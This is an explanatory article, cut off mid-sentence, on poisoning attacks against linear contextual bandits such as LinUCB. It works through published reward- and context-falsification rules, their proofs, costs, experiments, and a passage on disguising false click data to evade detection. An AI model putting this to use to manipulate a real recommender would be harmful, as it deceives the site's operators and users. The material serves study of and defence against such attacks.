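# Reward and context poisoning attacks on linear contextual bandits

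## What does a linear contextual bandit learn, and what can an attacker change?

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options, using some information about the situation each time, and learns only from the outcomes of the options it picked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine, whose payoff a gambler can learn only by playing it. Companies use these algorithms to pick news articles, advertisements and search results. In the linear version, the algorithm predicts each option's payoff as a weighted sum of numerical features.

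A bandit algorithm keeps adjusting to feedback, so an attacker can steer its later choices by falsifying that feedback, which is called a poisoning attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents such attacks on bandits that use no contextual information. The amount of falsification needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices the algorithm makes. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) extends these attacks to linear contextual bandits and adds an attack that falsifies the features instead of the outcomes.

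A news site makes a good running example. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, the best-known linear bandit algorithm, to choose the featured story on Yahoo's front page. Each visit is one round, the articles in the pool are the arms, and the context is the feature vector that the algorithm receives before it chooses. The simpler of the paper's two models represented each visitor by six numbers. Five measured how closely the visitor matched each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant 1. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not, so an article's expected reward is its click-through rate. On more than 33 million logged events, LinUCB collected 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the features.

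The site never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on an article it did not show. So the algorithm (the learner, from here on) has to spend some rounds on articles that look second-rate, in case its low opinion of them rests on bad luck. Regret measures what this costs. If the best article for a visitor has a 6% chance of a click and the learner shows one with a 4% chance, the regret for that round is 0.02, and the total over $T$ rounds is

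$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\text{expected reward of the best arm} - \text{expected reward of the chosen arm}\big).$$

A learner is no-regret if $R_T = o(T)$, meaning that $R_T/T$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. It can keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare or small. LinUCB is no-regret because its regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$.

### One parameter vector or many

Two versions of the linear model are in use, and most of what an attacker can do depends on which one the site runs.

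| | Separate-parameter model | Shared-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Features in round $t$ | one vector $x_t$ for all arms | a vector $x_{t,a}$ for each arm $a$ |
| Unknown to the learner | a vector $\theta_a$ for each arm | a single vector $\theta^*$ |
| Reward of the chosen arm $a_t$ | $r_t = x_t^\top \theta_{a_t} + \eta_t$ | $r_t = x_{t,a_t}^\top \theta^* + \eta_t$ |

Here $\eta_t$ is random noise that averages to zero. In the separate-parameter model, $x_t$ describes the visitor, and each article has its own weights for predicting how likely different visitors are to click on it. In the shared-parameter model, each article has its own description (how much politics or sport it contains, perhaps combined with facts about the visitor), and one set of weights turns any description into a predicted click rate. A site can also combine the two models, as in the hybrid Li and colleagues tested,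 which adds a shared term to the separate ones.

Papers name these models inconsistently, so results that look contradictory are sometimes about different models. Garcelon and colleagues use "linear contextual bandit" for the separate-parameter model. In *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022) use nearly the same phrase for a shared-parameter model whose feature vectors change from round to round. In *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) study a shared-parameter model with fixed feature vectors and call it a linear stochastic bandit.

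Suppose an attacker reports "no click" when a visitor clicked on a sports article. If each article, or arm, has its own parameters, the false report affects only the weights for that article. If all articles share one parameter, the false report enters the regression that serves every article. It lowers the estimated value of sport, and so lowers the prediction for every other article with some sport in it, including articles that nobody has seen yet. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker cannot promote some arms with only a small amount of tampering, and they attribute this to the coupling between arms.

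The separate-parameter model is a special case of the shared-parameter model. To write it in that form with $K$ arms and a visitor vector of length $d$, we give each arm a vector of length $Kd$ that holds the visitor's features in that arm's own block and zeros everywhere else. No two arms have a nonzero entry in the same position, so false data about one arm doesn't change the regression's estimates for the others.

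### One round of LinUCB

The formulas below are for the shared-parameter model. With separate parameters, the learner computes the same quantities separately for each arm and updates only those of the arm it chose. In the formulas, $x_s$ is the feature vector of the arm chosen in an earlier round $s$.

The learner starts from the design matrix,

$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top ,$$

which is large in directions where it has plenty of data and small where it has little. The constant $\lambda > 0$ keeps the matrix invertible before any data arrive. Ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the answer slightly towards zero, then gives the estimate

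$$\hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_{s<t} x_s r_s .$$

Around this estimate lies the confidence set, an ellipsoid of parameter vectors that remain plausible:

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|_{V_t} \le \beta_t\}, \qquad \|z\|_V = \sqrt{z^\top V z}.$$

The radius most analyses use comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*:

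$$\beta_t = R\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}} + S\sqrt{\lambda},$$

where $R$ bounds the noise and $S$ bounds the length of the true parameter vector. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the ellipsoid contains the truth. (Li and colleagues simply used a constant in place of $\beta_t$ and tuned it on a day of traffic.)

Finally the learner scores every arm and picks the highest:

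$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; x_{t,a}^\top\hat\theta_t + \beta_t \|x_{t,a}\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

The first term is the predicted reward, and the second is the bonus for uncertainty. Their sum is the highest reward that any parameter vector in the confidence set predicts for that arm.

The guarantee behind $\beta_t$ assumes noise that averages to zero, but an attacker's changes do not average to zero. Neither $V_t$ nor $\beta_t$ contains any rewards, so the ellipsoid shrinks under false rewards just as it would under true ones, but it is centered on the wrong point.

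For example, let the first feature be politics and the second sport, and set $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta_t = 1$. Article A is all politics, $(1, 0)$, and has received six clicks in nine showings. Article B is all sport, $(0, 1)$, and has received two clicks in three showings. Article C is half politics and half sport, $(0.5, 0.5)$, and has not been shown yet. The design matrix is diagonal with entries 10 and 4, and the sum of features times rewards is $(6, 2)$, so $\hat\theta_t = (0.6, 0.5)$.

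| Article | Estimate | Bonus | Score | Next score if the site records the click on B | Next score if the attacker erases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, politics | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| B, sport | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| C, mixed | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

B has the lowest estimate of the three, but the site still chooses B because the site has tried sport so little. Suppose the visitor clicks. If the click is recorded as a 1, the sport weight rises to 0.6 and the site chooses B again in the next round. If the attacker changes the 1 to a 0, the weight drops to 0.4 and the site chooses A instead.

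C moves too, although the site has never shown it: its estimate ends up at 0.5 instead of 0.6. Ding and colleagues write the general effect as an extra term in the ridge estimate. If the attacker adds $c_s$ to the reward in round $s$, the estimate shifts by

$$V_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t} c_s x_s ,$$

so one false reward moves the prediction for an arm with features $x$ by $c_s\, x^\top V_t^{-1} x_s$. For C that is $-1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = -0.1$. For A it is zero, since A and B have no feature in common here. "Spreads to all arms" is thus slightly too strong as a general statement, though among articles with overlapping descriptions it is close to the truth. Had each article kept its own parameters, C's estimate would have stayed at zero, with no data behind it, whatever happened to B.

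Two other learners are common targets. Linear Thompson sampling, in the version from *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012), draws a parameter vector from a normal distribution centred on the ridge estimate and picks the arm with the highest predicted reward under that vector. The distribution is wider in directions where the learner has less data. Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise picks the arm with the highest estimated reward.

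### What the attacker changes, and what it costs

Jun and colleagues assume that the attacker sits between the environment and the learner, so everything the learner receives passes through the attacker first. An attacker in this position can tamper with two things, the contexts and the rewards.

A reward attacker waits until the learner has chosen an arm and the visitor has responded, then replaces the reward $r_t$ with $\tilde r_t = r_t + c_t$. The attack cost is the total size of the changes, $\sum_{t=1}^T |c_t|$. When rewards are clicks, this is the number of flipped reports.

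A context attacker acts before the learner chooses and does not alter the reward. The learner receives a false vector $\tilde x_t$ in place of $x_t$ and bases its choice on it, but the true context still generates the reward. For example, if the attacker disguises a reader of political news as a sports fan, the site picks an article for a sports fan, but the visitor clicks or doesn't click according to her real interests. The learner then records her response with the false context. The attack can therefore change the current choice, and it also leaves a mismatched context and reward in the data for later regressions.

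In the separate-parameter model, the cost of this attack is $\sum_t \|\tilde x_t - x_t\|_2$, the total distance the attacker moves the contexts. When each arm has its own vector, Ding and colleagues add up the distances over all the arms in each round, including arms the learner doesn't choose. In the example above, changing C's vector from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 0.8)$ moves it by 0.3 and raises its score from 0.85 to 1.13, enough to beat B. Ding and colleagues also require the attacker to keep rewards between 0 and 1 and feature vectors at length at most 1, because values outside these normal ranges would reveal the attack.

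An attack usually counts as successful if the learner chooses the target arm in $T - o(T)$ of the $T$ rounds and the attack cost is $o(T)$. Garcelon and colleagues accept any arm from a target set, and Wang and colleagues state explicitly that the attack must work with high probability for every sufficiently large $T$.

The attack cost must be sublinear because the problem is trivial otherwise. An attacker free to rewrite everything can get any result, possibly with an attack cost greater than the damage done. The requirement also rules out the most natural plan, which is to inflate the target arm's rewards. If that plan works, the learner picks the target nearly every round, so the attacker has to alter the reward nearly every round to keep the target looking best. Jun and colleagues therefore lower the rewards of the other arms, because a learner that has settled on the target rarely tries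 those.

Both halves of the standard describe growth, not totals. Over a million rounds, an attack cost of $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and a cost of 1% of $T$ is 10,000, and only the first is sublinear. But a cost of $500\sqrt{T}$ is also sublinear, and it comes to 500,000. An attack can therefore meet the standard and still have an impractically high cost at any horizon a particular site will reach, so the constants and the experiments matter.

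### When the attacker moves, and what the attacker knows

The reward attacker described so far sees which arm the learner chose before deciding on a change. Work on robust learners calls this attacker a strong adversary. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also lets the adversary see the random noise in the reward. A weak adversary has to commit to a change before the learner chooses an arm.

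Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, showed that the difference comes down to bookkeeping. Picture an adversary who plans a change $\epsilon_t(a)$ for every arm ahead of each round. The strong measure counts only the change that lands on the chosen arm,

$$C = \sum_t |\epsilon_t(a_t)|,$$

while the weak measure counts the largest change in the plan, used or not:

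$$C_\infty = \sum_t \max_a |\epsilon_t(a)|.$$

Suppose an attacker plans, in each of 10,000 rounds, to subtract 0.5 from the reward if the learner chooses the sports article, and the learner chooses it 100 times. The total corruption is 50 by the strong measure, which counts only the changes actually made, and 5,000 by the weak one, which counts the planned change in every round.

The gap between the two measures disappears when the learner is deterministic. An adversary who can compute that the learner will choose the sports article next plans a change only for that round, so both measures equal 50. LinUCB is deterministic apart from how it breaks ties. Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy are randomized, so an adversary attacking them benefits from seeing the choice first.

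The advantage of seeing the learner's choice before corrupting the reward is clearest for a different family of learners, which choose arms at random and divide each observed reward by the probability of having chosen that arm. Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that a strong adversary can wait until the learner draws a rare arm. If that arm had a 1% chance of being drawn, the division multiplies any change to its reward by 100. A weak adversary, which must commit before the draw, gains nothing on average from this multiplication because the arm is drawn only 1% of the time. LinUCB does not divide by these probabilities, so a strong adversary does not have this particular advantage against it.

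Papers also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. An oracle attacker knows the true parameters, and hence every arm's true expected reward. Jun and colleagues call the attack trivial in that case, but say that attackers almost never have this knowledge in practice. Their own attacks need only the rewards the attacker has observed. A white-box attacker can read the learner's internal estimates, while a black-box attacker has to work from the traffic. Oracle and white-box knowledge are independent. For example, someone with access to the site's servers may know exactly what LinUCB currently estimates but know no more than LinUCB does about how visitors really behave.

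The context attacker of Garcelon and colleagues needs white-box access because it acts before the learner chooses an arm. It must compute which arm LinUCB would pick from the true context, and it alters the context only if that arm is outside the target set. If the learner picks at random, the attacker can't compute the choice in advance, and their proof does not cover Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy.

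## How do false rewards steer a learner that keeps separate parameters for each arm?

Contextual ACE, the reward attack of Garcelon and colleagues, adapts two attacks on bandits without contexts. Jun and colleagues attacked epsilon-greedy and UCB, the context-free method that LinUCB extends, by lowering the rewards of every arm except the target. Liu and Shroff (2019) then proposed ACE ("adaptive attack by constant estimation") in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. The ACE attacker uses confidence bounds on the true rewards to decide how much to lower each reward, and doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner runs.

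With contexts, the target article has to look best for every visitor, whether they prefer sports or politics. Separate parameters make this possible because false rewards for another article don't change the estimates for the target, whereas they generally would if all arms shared one parameter vector.

### Three rules for falsifying a reward

In the simplest version, the attacker leaves the reward alone whenever the learner chooses the target arm $a^\dagger$. Otherwise the attacker replaces it with random noise $\eta'_t$ that averages to zero:

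$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } a_t = a^\dagger \\ \eta'_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To use this noise rule, the attacker needs to know only which arm the learner chose, roughly how noisy rewards normally are, and that every arm's expected reward is above zero. The attacker doesn't have to estimate anything or see the true reward. When rewards are clicks, they average zero only if every one is 0, so the attacker erases every click on non-target articles. The rule also works for several target arms if the attacker leaves all their rewards unchanged.

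Cutting a rival all the way to zero is often more than the job requires. Under the gap rule, which carries ACE over to contexts, the attacker runs a separate set of ridge regressions on the true rewards, builds a confidence set $\mathcal{C}_{t,a}$ for each arm, and computes

$$g_t = (1-\gamma)\min_{\theta\in\mathcal{C}_{t,a^\dagger}} x_t^\top\theta \;-\; \max_{\theta\in\mathcal{C}_{t,a_t}} x_t^\top\theta .$$

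The first term is a pessimistic estimate of what the target is worth to this visitor, reduced by a fraction $\gamma$. The second is an optimistic estimate of what the arm the learner chose is worth. If $g_t$ is negative, the attacker adds it to the reward, lowering the reward by at most 1. As long as the confidence sets contain the true parameters, the chosen arm then appears to be worth at most $1-\gamma$ times as much as the target.

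Under the gap rule, the size of the cut changes as the attacker's confidence sets shrink, so the rivals' apparent rewards drift. A no-regret guarantee for a fixed problem need not hold for one that drifts. Garcelon and colleagues raise this point about ACE itself, although Liu and Shroff state a theorem that ACE succeeds against any learner with $O(\log T)$ regret, at an attack cost of $O(\log T)$. ACE's formula also has no factor like $1-\gamma$, so as the confidence bounds tighten, a rival's apparent reward rises towards the target's. In the limit the two arms tie, and a regret guarantee does not determine which of them the learner will choose.

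An attacker who knows the learner's algorithm can do without a floor under the rewards. The attack by Jun and colleagues on UCB shows how. UCB gives an arm it has tried $N$ times a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/N}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise. After each choice of a rival, the attacker cuts the reward just enough to hold that rival's average at least $\Delta_0$ below a cautious estimate of the target's. UCB then returns to the rival only while the bonus exceeds $\Delta_0$, which limits it to about $9\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta_0^2$ tries. With $\sigma = \Delta_0 = 0.1$ and a million rounds, that is roughly 126 tries per rival, however poor the target is, because the attacker picks the margin. (A later attack, in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), costs only on the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$, and the same paper proves the first lower bound on the cost.)

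Garcelon and colleagues offer a rule specific to LinUCB for unbounded rewards. They state that the total change it makes to the rewards is $O(\log T)$ but give no proof.

| Rule | What the attacker must know | What Garcelon and colleagues prove |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | the chosen arm, the noise level, and that expected rewards are positive | success at $o(T)$ cost against any no-regret learner |
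| Gap | the context, chosen arm and true reward in each round, plus the bounds needed for confidence sets | no general result for no-regret learners, but a result for Exp4 |
| LinUCB-specific | that the learner is LinUCB | nothing |

The Exp4 learner works out which of several advisers, called experts, to follow when rewards may change arbitrarily over time. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the noise rule and the gap rule both succeed against it in expectation if one expert recommends the target in all but $o(T)$ rounds.

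### Why the noise rule works on every no-regret learner

The proof assumes that each arm's expected reward lies above 0 and is at most 1 in every context. Let

$$\Delta = \min_x\, x^\top\theta_{a^\dagger}$$

be the target's expected reward from the visitor who likes it least.

The learner receives a true reward, with mean $x_t^\top\theta_{a^\dagger}$, when it chooses the target arm, and zero-mean noise when it chooses any other arm. An unattacked linear contextual bandit could produce exactly these data if the target had its real parameter vector and every other arm had a parameter vector of zeros. This false problem is stationary, since its parameters never change and do not depend on the learner's actions. Its noise is also within the bound required for the learner's regret guarantee, so the guarantee applies in full.

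In the false problem the target is the best arm for every visitor, by at least $\Delta$. Each round in which the learner chooses another arm therefore adds at least $\Delta$ to its regret there. If $f(T)$ is the learner's regret bound and $N(T)$ the number of rounds it spends on other arms, then with high probability

$$\Delta\, N(T) \le f(T), \qquad\text{so}\qquad N(T) \le \frac{f(T)}{\Delta}.$$

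A no-regret learner has $f(T) = o(T)$, and $\Delta$ is a constant, so the learner chooses the target in all but $o(T)$ rounds.

The same count bounds the total cost, because the attacker changes rewards only in those $N(T)$ rounds. The published proof takes each change to be no larger than the arm's expected reward, which is at most 1, but $|r_t - \eta'_t|$ also includes the true noise and the false noise. On average, these add at most $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ per falsified round, so the total cost is still $o(T)$.

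A better learner is still vulnerable to this attack. The false rewards produce the same data as an honest problem in which the other articles really are worthless, so a learner that does well in the honest problem must settle on the target when attacked. This applies even to learners built to withstand corruption, such as that of Ding and colleagues, whenever they are no-regret without an attack, although they can force the attacker to corrupt the rewards more.

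The proof uses the assumption of positive rewards through $\Delta$. If the target's expected reward were $-0.1$ for some visitors, the learner would rate zero-mean noise above the target for them and keep showing them other articles. The proof also needs the target's minimum expected reward across contexts to be positive, because with infinitely many contexts the expected reward could be positive at each one and still come arbitrarily close to zero. The upper bound on rewards limits the attack's cost by capping the expected reward that the attacker has to remove in any one round.

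A NeurIPS reviewer of Garcelon and colleagues raised two objections. First, requiring every arm to have a positive reward in every context confines the contexts to a region where all the parameter vectors give positive predictions, whereas the standard model allows any context of bounded length. Second, an attacker who knows the minimum reward has a much easier task than the attacker of Jun and colleagues, who doesn't need to know it. Garcelon and colleagues replied that bounded rewards are hard to avoid when the attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm, and the reviewer later accepted this. The reply is fair for this proof, because an attacker who doesn't know the minimum reward has to estimate how far to lower rewards, and as those estimates improve, the false problem presented to the learner changes.

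The assumption is not very restrictive for clicks and purchases, because their counts cannot be negative. It is more restrictive for rewards such as profit, which can be negative for some customers.

### A target worth 0.2 against a rival worth 0.9

Suppose the target arm has an expected reward of 0.2 for every visitor and its rival has 0.9. Without an attack, the learner settles on the rival. The gap rule is applied with $\gamma = 0.22$. If the attacker knows early on only that the target's expected reward is between 0.1 and 0.3 and the rival's is between 0.8 and 1.0, then $g_t = 0.78\times0.1 - 1.0 = -0.922$. Much later, when the attacker knows both values almost exactly, $g_t = 0.78\times0.2 - 0.9 = -0.744$.

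| | Rival's apparent worth | Target's lead | Average cut per falsified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.900 | −0.700 | 0 |
| Noise rule | 0 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| Gap rule, early | −0.022 | 0.222 | 0.922 |
| Gap rule, late | 0.156 | 0.044 | 0.744 |

Suppose the learner's regret over a million rounds is at most 2,000. Under the noise rule, each choice of the rival adds 0.2 to the regret in the false problem, so the learner chooses the rival at most 10,000 times. Leaving noise aside, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of at most $0.9\times10{,}000 = 9{,}000$. The learner forgoes 0.7 in each of the other 990,000 rounds, or 693,000 in total. Lifting the target above 0.9 instead would require the attacker to change the rewards by a total of about 700,000.

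The target arm's value determines how many rewards the attacker must falsify, while the rival arm's value determines only how much each of those rewards must change. If the target's value is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the limit rises from 10,000 falsified rounds to 100,000. Many articles have click-through rates of a few percent, so a news site is closer to the 0.02 case. Because $\Delta$ is a minimum over visitors, one small group that dislikes the target is enough to weaken the guarantee for everyone.

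The late gap rule subtracts less each time but leaves a lead of only 0.044, so the learner may need longer to tell the arms apart. The regret calculation can't give the length of any delay, because the false problem is no longer stationary.

A limit on the size of each change can stop the attack altogether. If the attacker can subtract at most 0.5, the rival still appears to be worth 0.4, twice as much as the target. Jun and colleagues prove that, for bandits without contexts, subtracting a constant amount from every rival's reward succeeds if that amount exceeds the largest gap between a rival and the target, and fails if it is smaller. Garcelon and colleagues note that the noise rule may be unusable under such a limit because its cuts don't get smaller over time. The gap rule gives the attacker some control through $\gamma$, but it also fails if the limit is tight enough.

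### How fast LinUCB gives in

For a learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the general proof allows a cost that grows like $\sqrt T$. Garcelon and colleagues give a sharper bound for LinUCB under the noise rule. With high probability, the number of rounds it spends on arms other than the target is at most

$$\frac{64K\sigma^2\lambda S^2}{\Delta^2}\left(d\,\log\frac{\lambda + TL^2/d}{\delta^2}\right)^2 ,$$

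where $K$ is the number of arms, $d$ the number of features, $L$ a bound on the length of the contexts, $S$ a bound on the length of the parameter vectors, and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The logarithm is squared. The paper's abstract nevertheless gives the growth of the changes as $O(\log T)$, which this formula doesn't support. The appendix that the paper cites for the derivation contains pseudocode for the learners and no derivation.

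A standard argument shows where two logarithms come from. Suppose LinUCB chooses a rival $j$ in the false problem, at a time when its confidence sets contain the false problem's parameters. The target's score is at least $\Delta$, so the rival's must be too. But the rival's parameter vector is zero there, so its score is at most twice its bonus:

$$2\,\beta_{t,j}\,\|x_t\|_{V_{t,j}^{-1}} \ge \Delta .$$

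Squaring this and adding it up over all the rounds in which LinUCB chooses $j$ gives

$$N_j(T) \le \frac{4\beta_{T,j}^2}{\Delta^2}\sum_{t:\,a_t=j}\|x_t\|^2_{V_{t,j}^{-1}} .$$

A lemma of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues shows that the sum grows like $d\log T$. Each new observation shrinks the uncertainty in its own direction, so the terms can't stay large. The squared radius $\beta_{T,j}^2$ also grows like $d\log T$, so the product grows like $d^2(\log T)^2$, which matches the printed exponent. At a million rounds, $(\ln T)^2$ is about 191, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

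The constants in the printed bound are less convincing. The bound multiplies the noise $\sigma^2$ by $\lambda S^2$, so it falls to zero when there is no noise, yet LinUCB still has to try the other arms a few times in that case. The bound is also loose. With the settings of the synthetic experiments below, it is at least 220,000 non-target rounds in a million, whatever the target is worth, while LinUCB chose non-target arms in about 4,400 rounds.

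### A million rounds on three data sets

Garcelon and colleagues generated 40 random problems and ran four learners on each for a million rounds, with a single target arm. The synthetic problems had 10 arms, 30 features and 10 possible contexts. The others came from Jester, a collection of joke ratings, and MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They kept 40 jokes from Jester, along with the 19,181 users who had rated all of them, and 3,794 films from MovieLens with at least 1,000 ratings each. They extracted features by matrix factorization, which assigns a short vector to each user and each item so that the product of the two vectors approximates the user's rating of the item. The MovieLens rewards are these products, rescaled and with artificial noise added, so they fit the linear model by construction. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when real people's responses are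 not linear.

The table gives the average number of rounds, out of a million, in which each learner chose the target. The gap rule used $\gamma = 0.22$ on the synthetic problems and $0.5$ on the other two.

| Data | Learner | No attack | Noise rule | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | LinUCB | 86,700 | 995,600 | 996,200 |
| | Linear Thompson sampling | 91,700 | 977,900 | 999,000 |
| | Epsilon-greedy | 111,400 | 999,800 | 999,800 |
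| | Exp4 | 93,900 | 993,700 | 992,800 |
| Jester | LinUCB | 23,500 | 862,100 | 921,100 |
| | Linear Thompson sampling | 23,400 | 784,700 | 976,700 |
| | Epsilon-greedy | 21,900 | 999,600 | 999,800 |
| | Exp4 | 29,100 | 988,500 | 989,200 |
| MovieLens | LinUCB | 25,000 | 931,500 | 944,700 |
| | Linear Thompson sampling | 30,200 | 845,500 | 990,300 |
| | Epsilon-greedy | 3,200 | 999,300 | 999,800 |
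| | Exp4 | 18,000 | 934,300 | 936,200 |

The attacks work, but the weakest result is for linear Thompson sampling on Jester under the noise rule, where the learner still chose other jokes in more than a fifth of the rounds. This is consistent with the theorem, because the fraction only has to go to zero eventually, and a million rounds may not be long enough. This attack also required much more tampering. The noise rule falsifies every non-target reward, so the attacker had to tamper about 215,000 times, compared with 4,400 for LinUCB on the synthetic data.

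Although the gap rule lacks a general proof, it produced more target choices than the noise rule in every comparison but one of the twelve, Exp4 on synthetic data. This is probably because the attacker's confidence sets stay wide for arms the learner seldom tries. Wide sets lead to large reward cuts, which can push a rival's apparent reward below zero, as in the early row of the worked example. Garcelon and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ on the synthetic data. The total cost hardly changed until $\gamma$ came close to zero, where the number of target choices collapsed because the rivals looked almost as good as the target.

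Garcelon and colleagues set up their Exp4 runs in the attacker's favour. Of the ten experts they gave the learner, eight advised at random, one recommended the best arm and one always recommended the target. That last expert meets the condition in their theorem, but a site would have no reason to include it.

The epsilon-greedy results don't match the stated exploration rate. The paper gives the probability of a random choice as $1/\sqrt t$, which means about 2,000 random choices in a million rounds. On the synthetic problems, nine in ten of those, or about 1,800, should pick an arm other than the target, but the reported averages leave fewer than 200 rounds for all the other arms together. The learner in the experiment probably explored less than the paper says, which would reduce how much an attacker has to alter the rewards.

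### Could the learner notice?

Garcelon and colleagues consider the noise rule hard for a learner with no prior knowledge to detect, since the false rewards are stationary and have the kind of noise the learner expects. They add that very low rewards are normal in advertising but would look suspicious elsewhere. They call the gap rule easy to detect because it makes rewards drift. A learner that already has data on each arm can compare its old average reward with the new one. They did not test a detector on either rule.

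Comparing old and new averages would also catch the noise rule if the attack began after the site had collected honest data. In the two-arm example, the rival's average would drop from 0.9 to 0 as soon as the attack began. Even without older data, the site's operators would soon have reason to suspect an attack if they knew roughly how often people click. An article with a true click-through rate of 4% has about a 1 in 3,500 chance of getting no clicks in 200 showings, and under the noise rule every article except the target would get none.

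An attacker could make the false rewards less suspicious by reporting some clicks on the rival articles. The proof requires the rivals' false rewards to have a fixed average below the target's lowest average reward, but that fixed average can be above zero. If at least 2% of every kind of visitor clicks on the target, the attacker can report random clicks on the other articles at a rate of 1%. The false problem is still stationary, and it is still linear if the context includes a constant feature, as it did in the Yahoo experiment. The rivals then look unpopular instead of broken. However, the target's minimum lead shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1, which doubles the general bound on the number of rewards the attacker must falsify and quadruples the bound for LinUCB. The attacker also has to know in advance that the target's click-through rate never falls below 2%.

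## Why can some arms not be promoted when all arms share one parameter vector?

Attacks like the noise rule depend on each arm having its own parameters. Wang and colleagues proved that when all arms share one parameter vector, the coupling between arms makes some target arms impossible to promote with any attack of sublinear cost, even against plain LinUCB. Their proof assumes that each arm keeps the same feature vector in every round.

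The paper's example has three arms and the true parameter vector $(1,1)$. The last column below gives each arm's estimated reward for a learner whose parameter estimate is $(\alpha,1)$.

| Arm | Features | True expected reward | Apparent worth under $(\alpha,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $(0,1)$ | 1 | $1$ |
| Second | $(1,2)$ | 3 | $2+\alpha$ |
| Third | $(-1,2)$ | 1 | $2-\alpha$ |

(The model limits vectors to length 1. Wang and colleagues note that dividing every coordinate by 10 meets the limit and leaves the conclusion unchanged.)

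Suppose an attacker could change the rewards by a total of only $o(T)$ and make LinUCB choose the target in all but $o(T)$ rounds. LinUCB would then have nearly $T$ rewards from the target, and the attacker's effect on their average would shrink to zero. LinUCB would therefore estimate the target's reward at about 1, which fixes the second coordinate of its parameter estimate near 1. The attacker could still change the first coordinate, $\alpha$, but the estimated rewards of the second and third arms would be about $2+\alpha$ and $2-\alpha$. These average 2, so at least one of them would be about 2 or more. The target's uncertainty bonus couldn't close that gap, because the bonus is close to zero for an arm with so much data. LinUCB would therefore stop choosing the target, which contradicts the assumption that the attack worked.

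The attack is easy without the third arm. The attacker picks $\alpha=-2$ and lowers the second arm's reward by 3 on average whenever LinUCB chooses it. That arm then appears to be worth 0, while the target still has its true reward of 1. If the third arm is present, the same false parameter vector would make it look worth 4, which is more than the target.

An attacker can promote the third arm in the same environment, even though its true reward is 1, the same as the target's, so the target's low reward does not explain why it cannot be promoted. The false vector $(-1,0)$ keeps the third arm's reward at 1 and makes the other two arms appear to have rewards of 0 and −1. Attackability therefore depends on both the environment and the target.

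### The attackability index

Write $x_\dagger$ for the target's feature vector and $\mu = x_\dagger^\top\theta^*$ for its true expected reward. The true parameter vector splits into a part along the target and a part orthogonal to it:

$$\theta^* = \theta_\parallel + \theta_\perp, \qquad \theta_\parallel = \frac{\mu}{\|x_\dagger\|_2^2}\,x_\dagger .$$

In the example these are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Only the first part affects the target's reward. The attacker can therefore swap the second part for any other vector orthogonal to the target, and the target's honest rewards will still fit the false parameter vector. What remains is to find a swap that pushes every rival below $\mu$. Wang and colleagues look for the one that does so by the widest margin:

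$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,v}\;\; & \epsilon \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \mu \ge \epsilon + x_a^\top(\theta_\parallel + v) \quad\text{for every rival } a,\\
& x_\dagger^\top v = 0,\\
& \|\theta_\parallel + v\|_2 \le 1 .
\end{aligned}$$

The best margin $\epsilon^*$ is the attackability index, and the vector $v$ that achieves it is the certificate. The last constraint keeps the false parameter vector within the length the model allows, so false rewards stay on the same scale as true ones. The problem is convex, and standard software solves it quickly.

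Their main theorem is that an environment is attackable for a given target if and only if $\epsilon^* > 0$. This index depends on the rivals' feature vectors and the target's own reward, but not on the rivals' true rewards, so it is the same whether a rival is slightly better than the target or ten times better.

### A positive index is enough for an attack

Suppose $\epsilon^*>0$, and let $\tilde\theta = \theta_\parallel + v$ be the false parameter vector built from the certificate. Wang and colleagues' oracle attack does not change the reward when the learner chooses the target arm. When the learner chooses another arm $a$, the attacker replaces the reward with $x_a^\top\tilde\theta$ plus random noise.

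As under the noise rule, the learner receives the data of an honest problem, here one with parameter vector $\tilde\theta$, in which the target is the best arm by at least $\epsilon^*$. By the same count as before, a learner whose regret in that false problem is at most $R_T$ can choose rivals at most $R_T/\epsilon^*$ times. Each falsified reward changes the expected reward by at most 2, because features and parameter vectors have length at most 1, and the noise adds a bounded amount on average. The total cost is therefore of order

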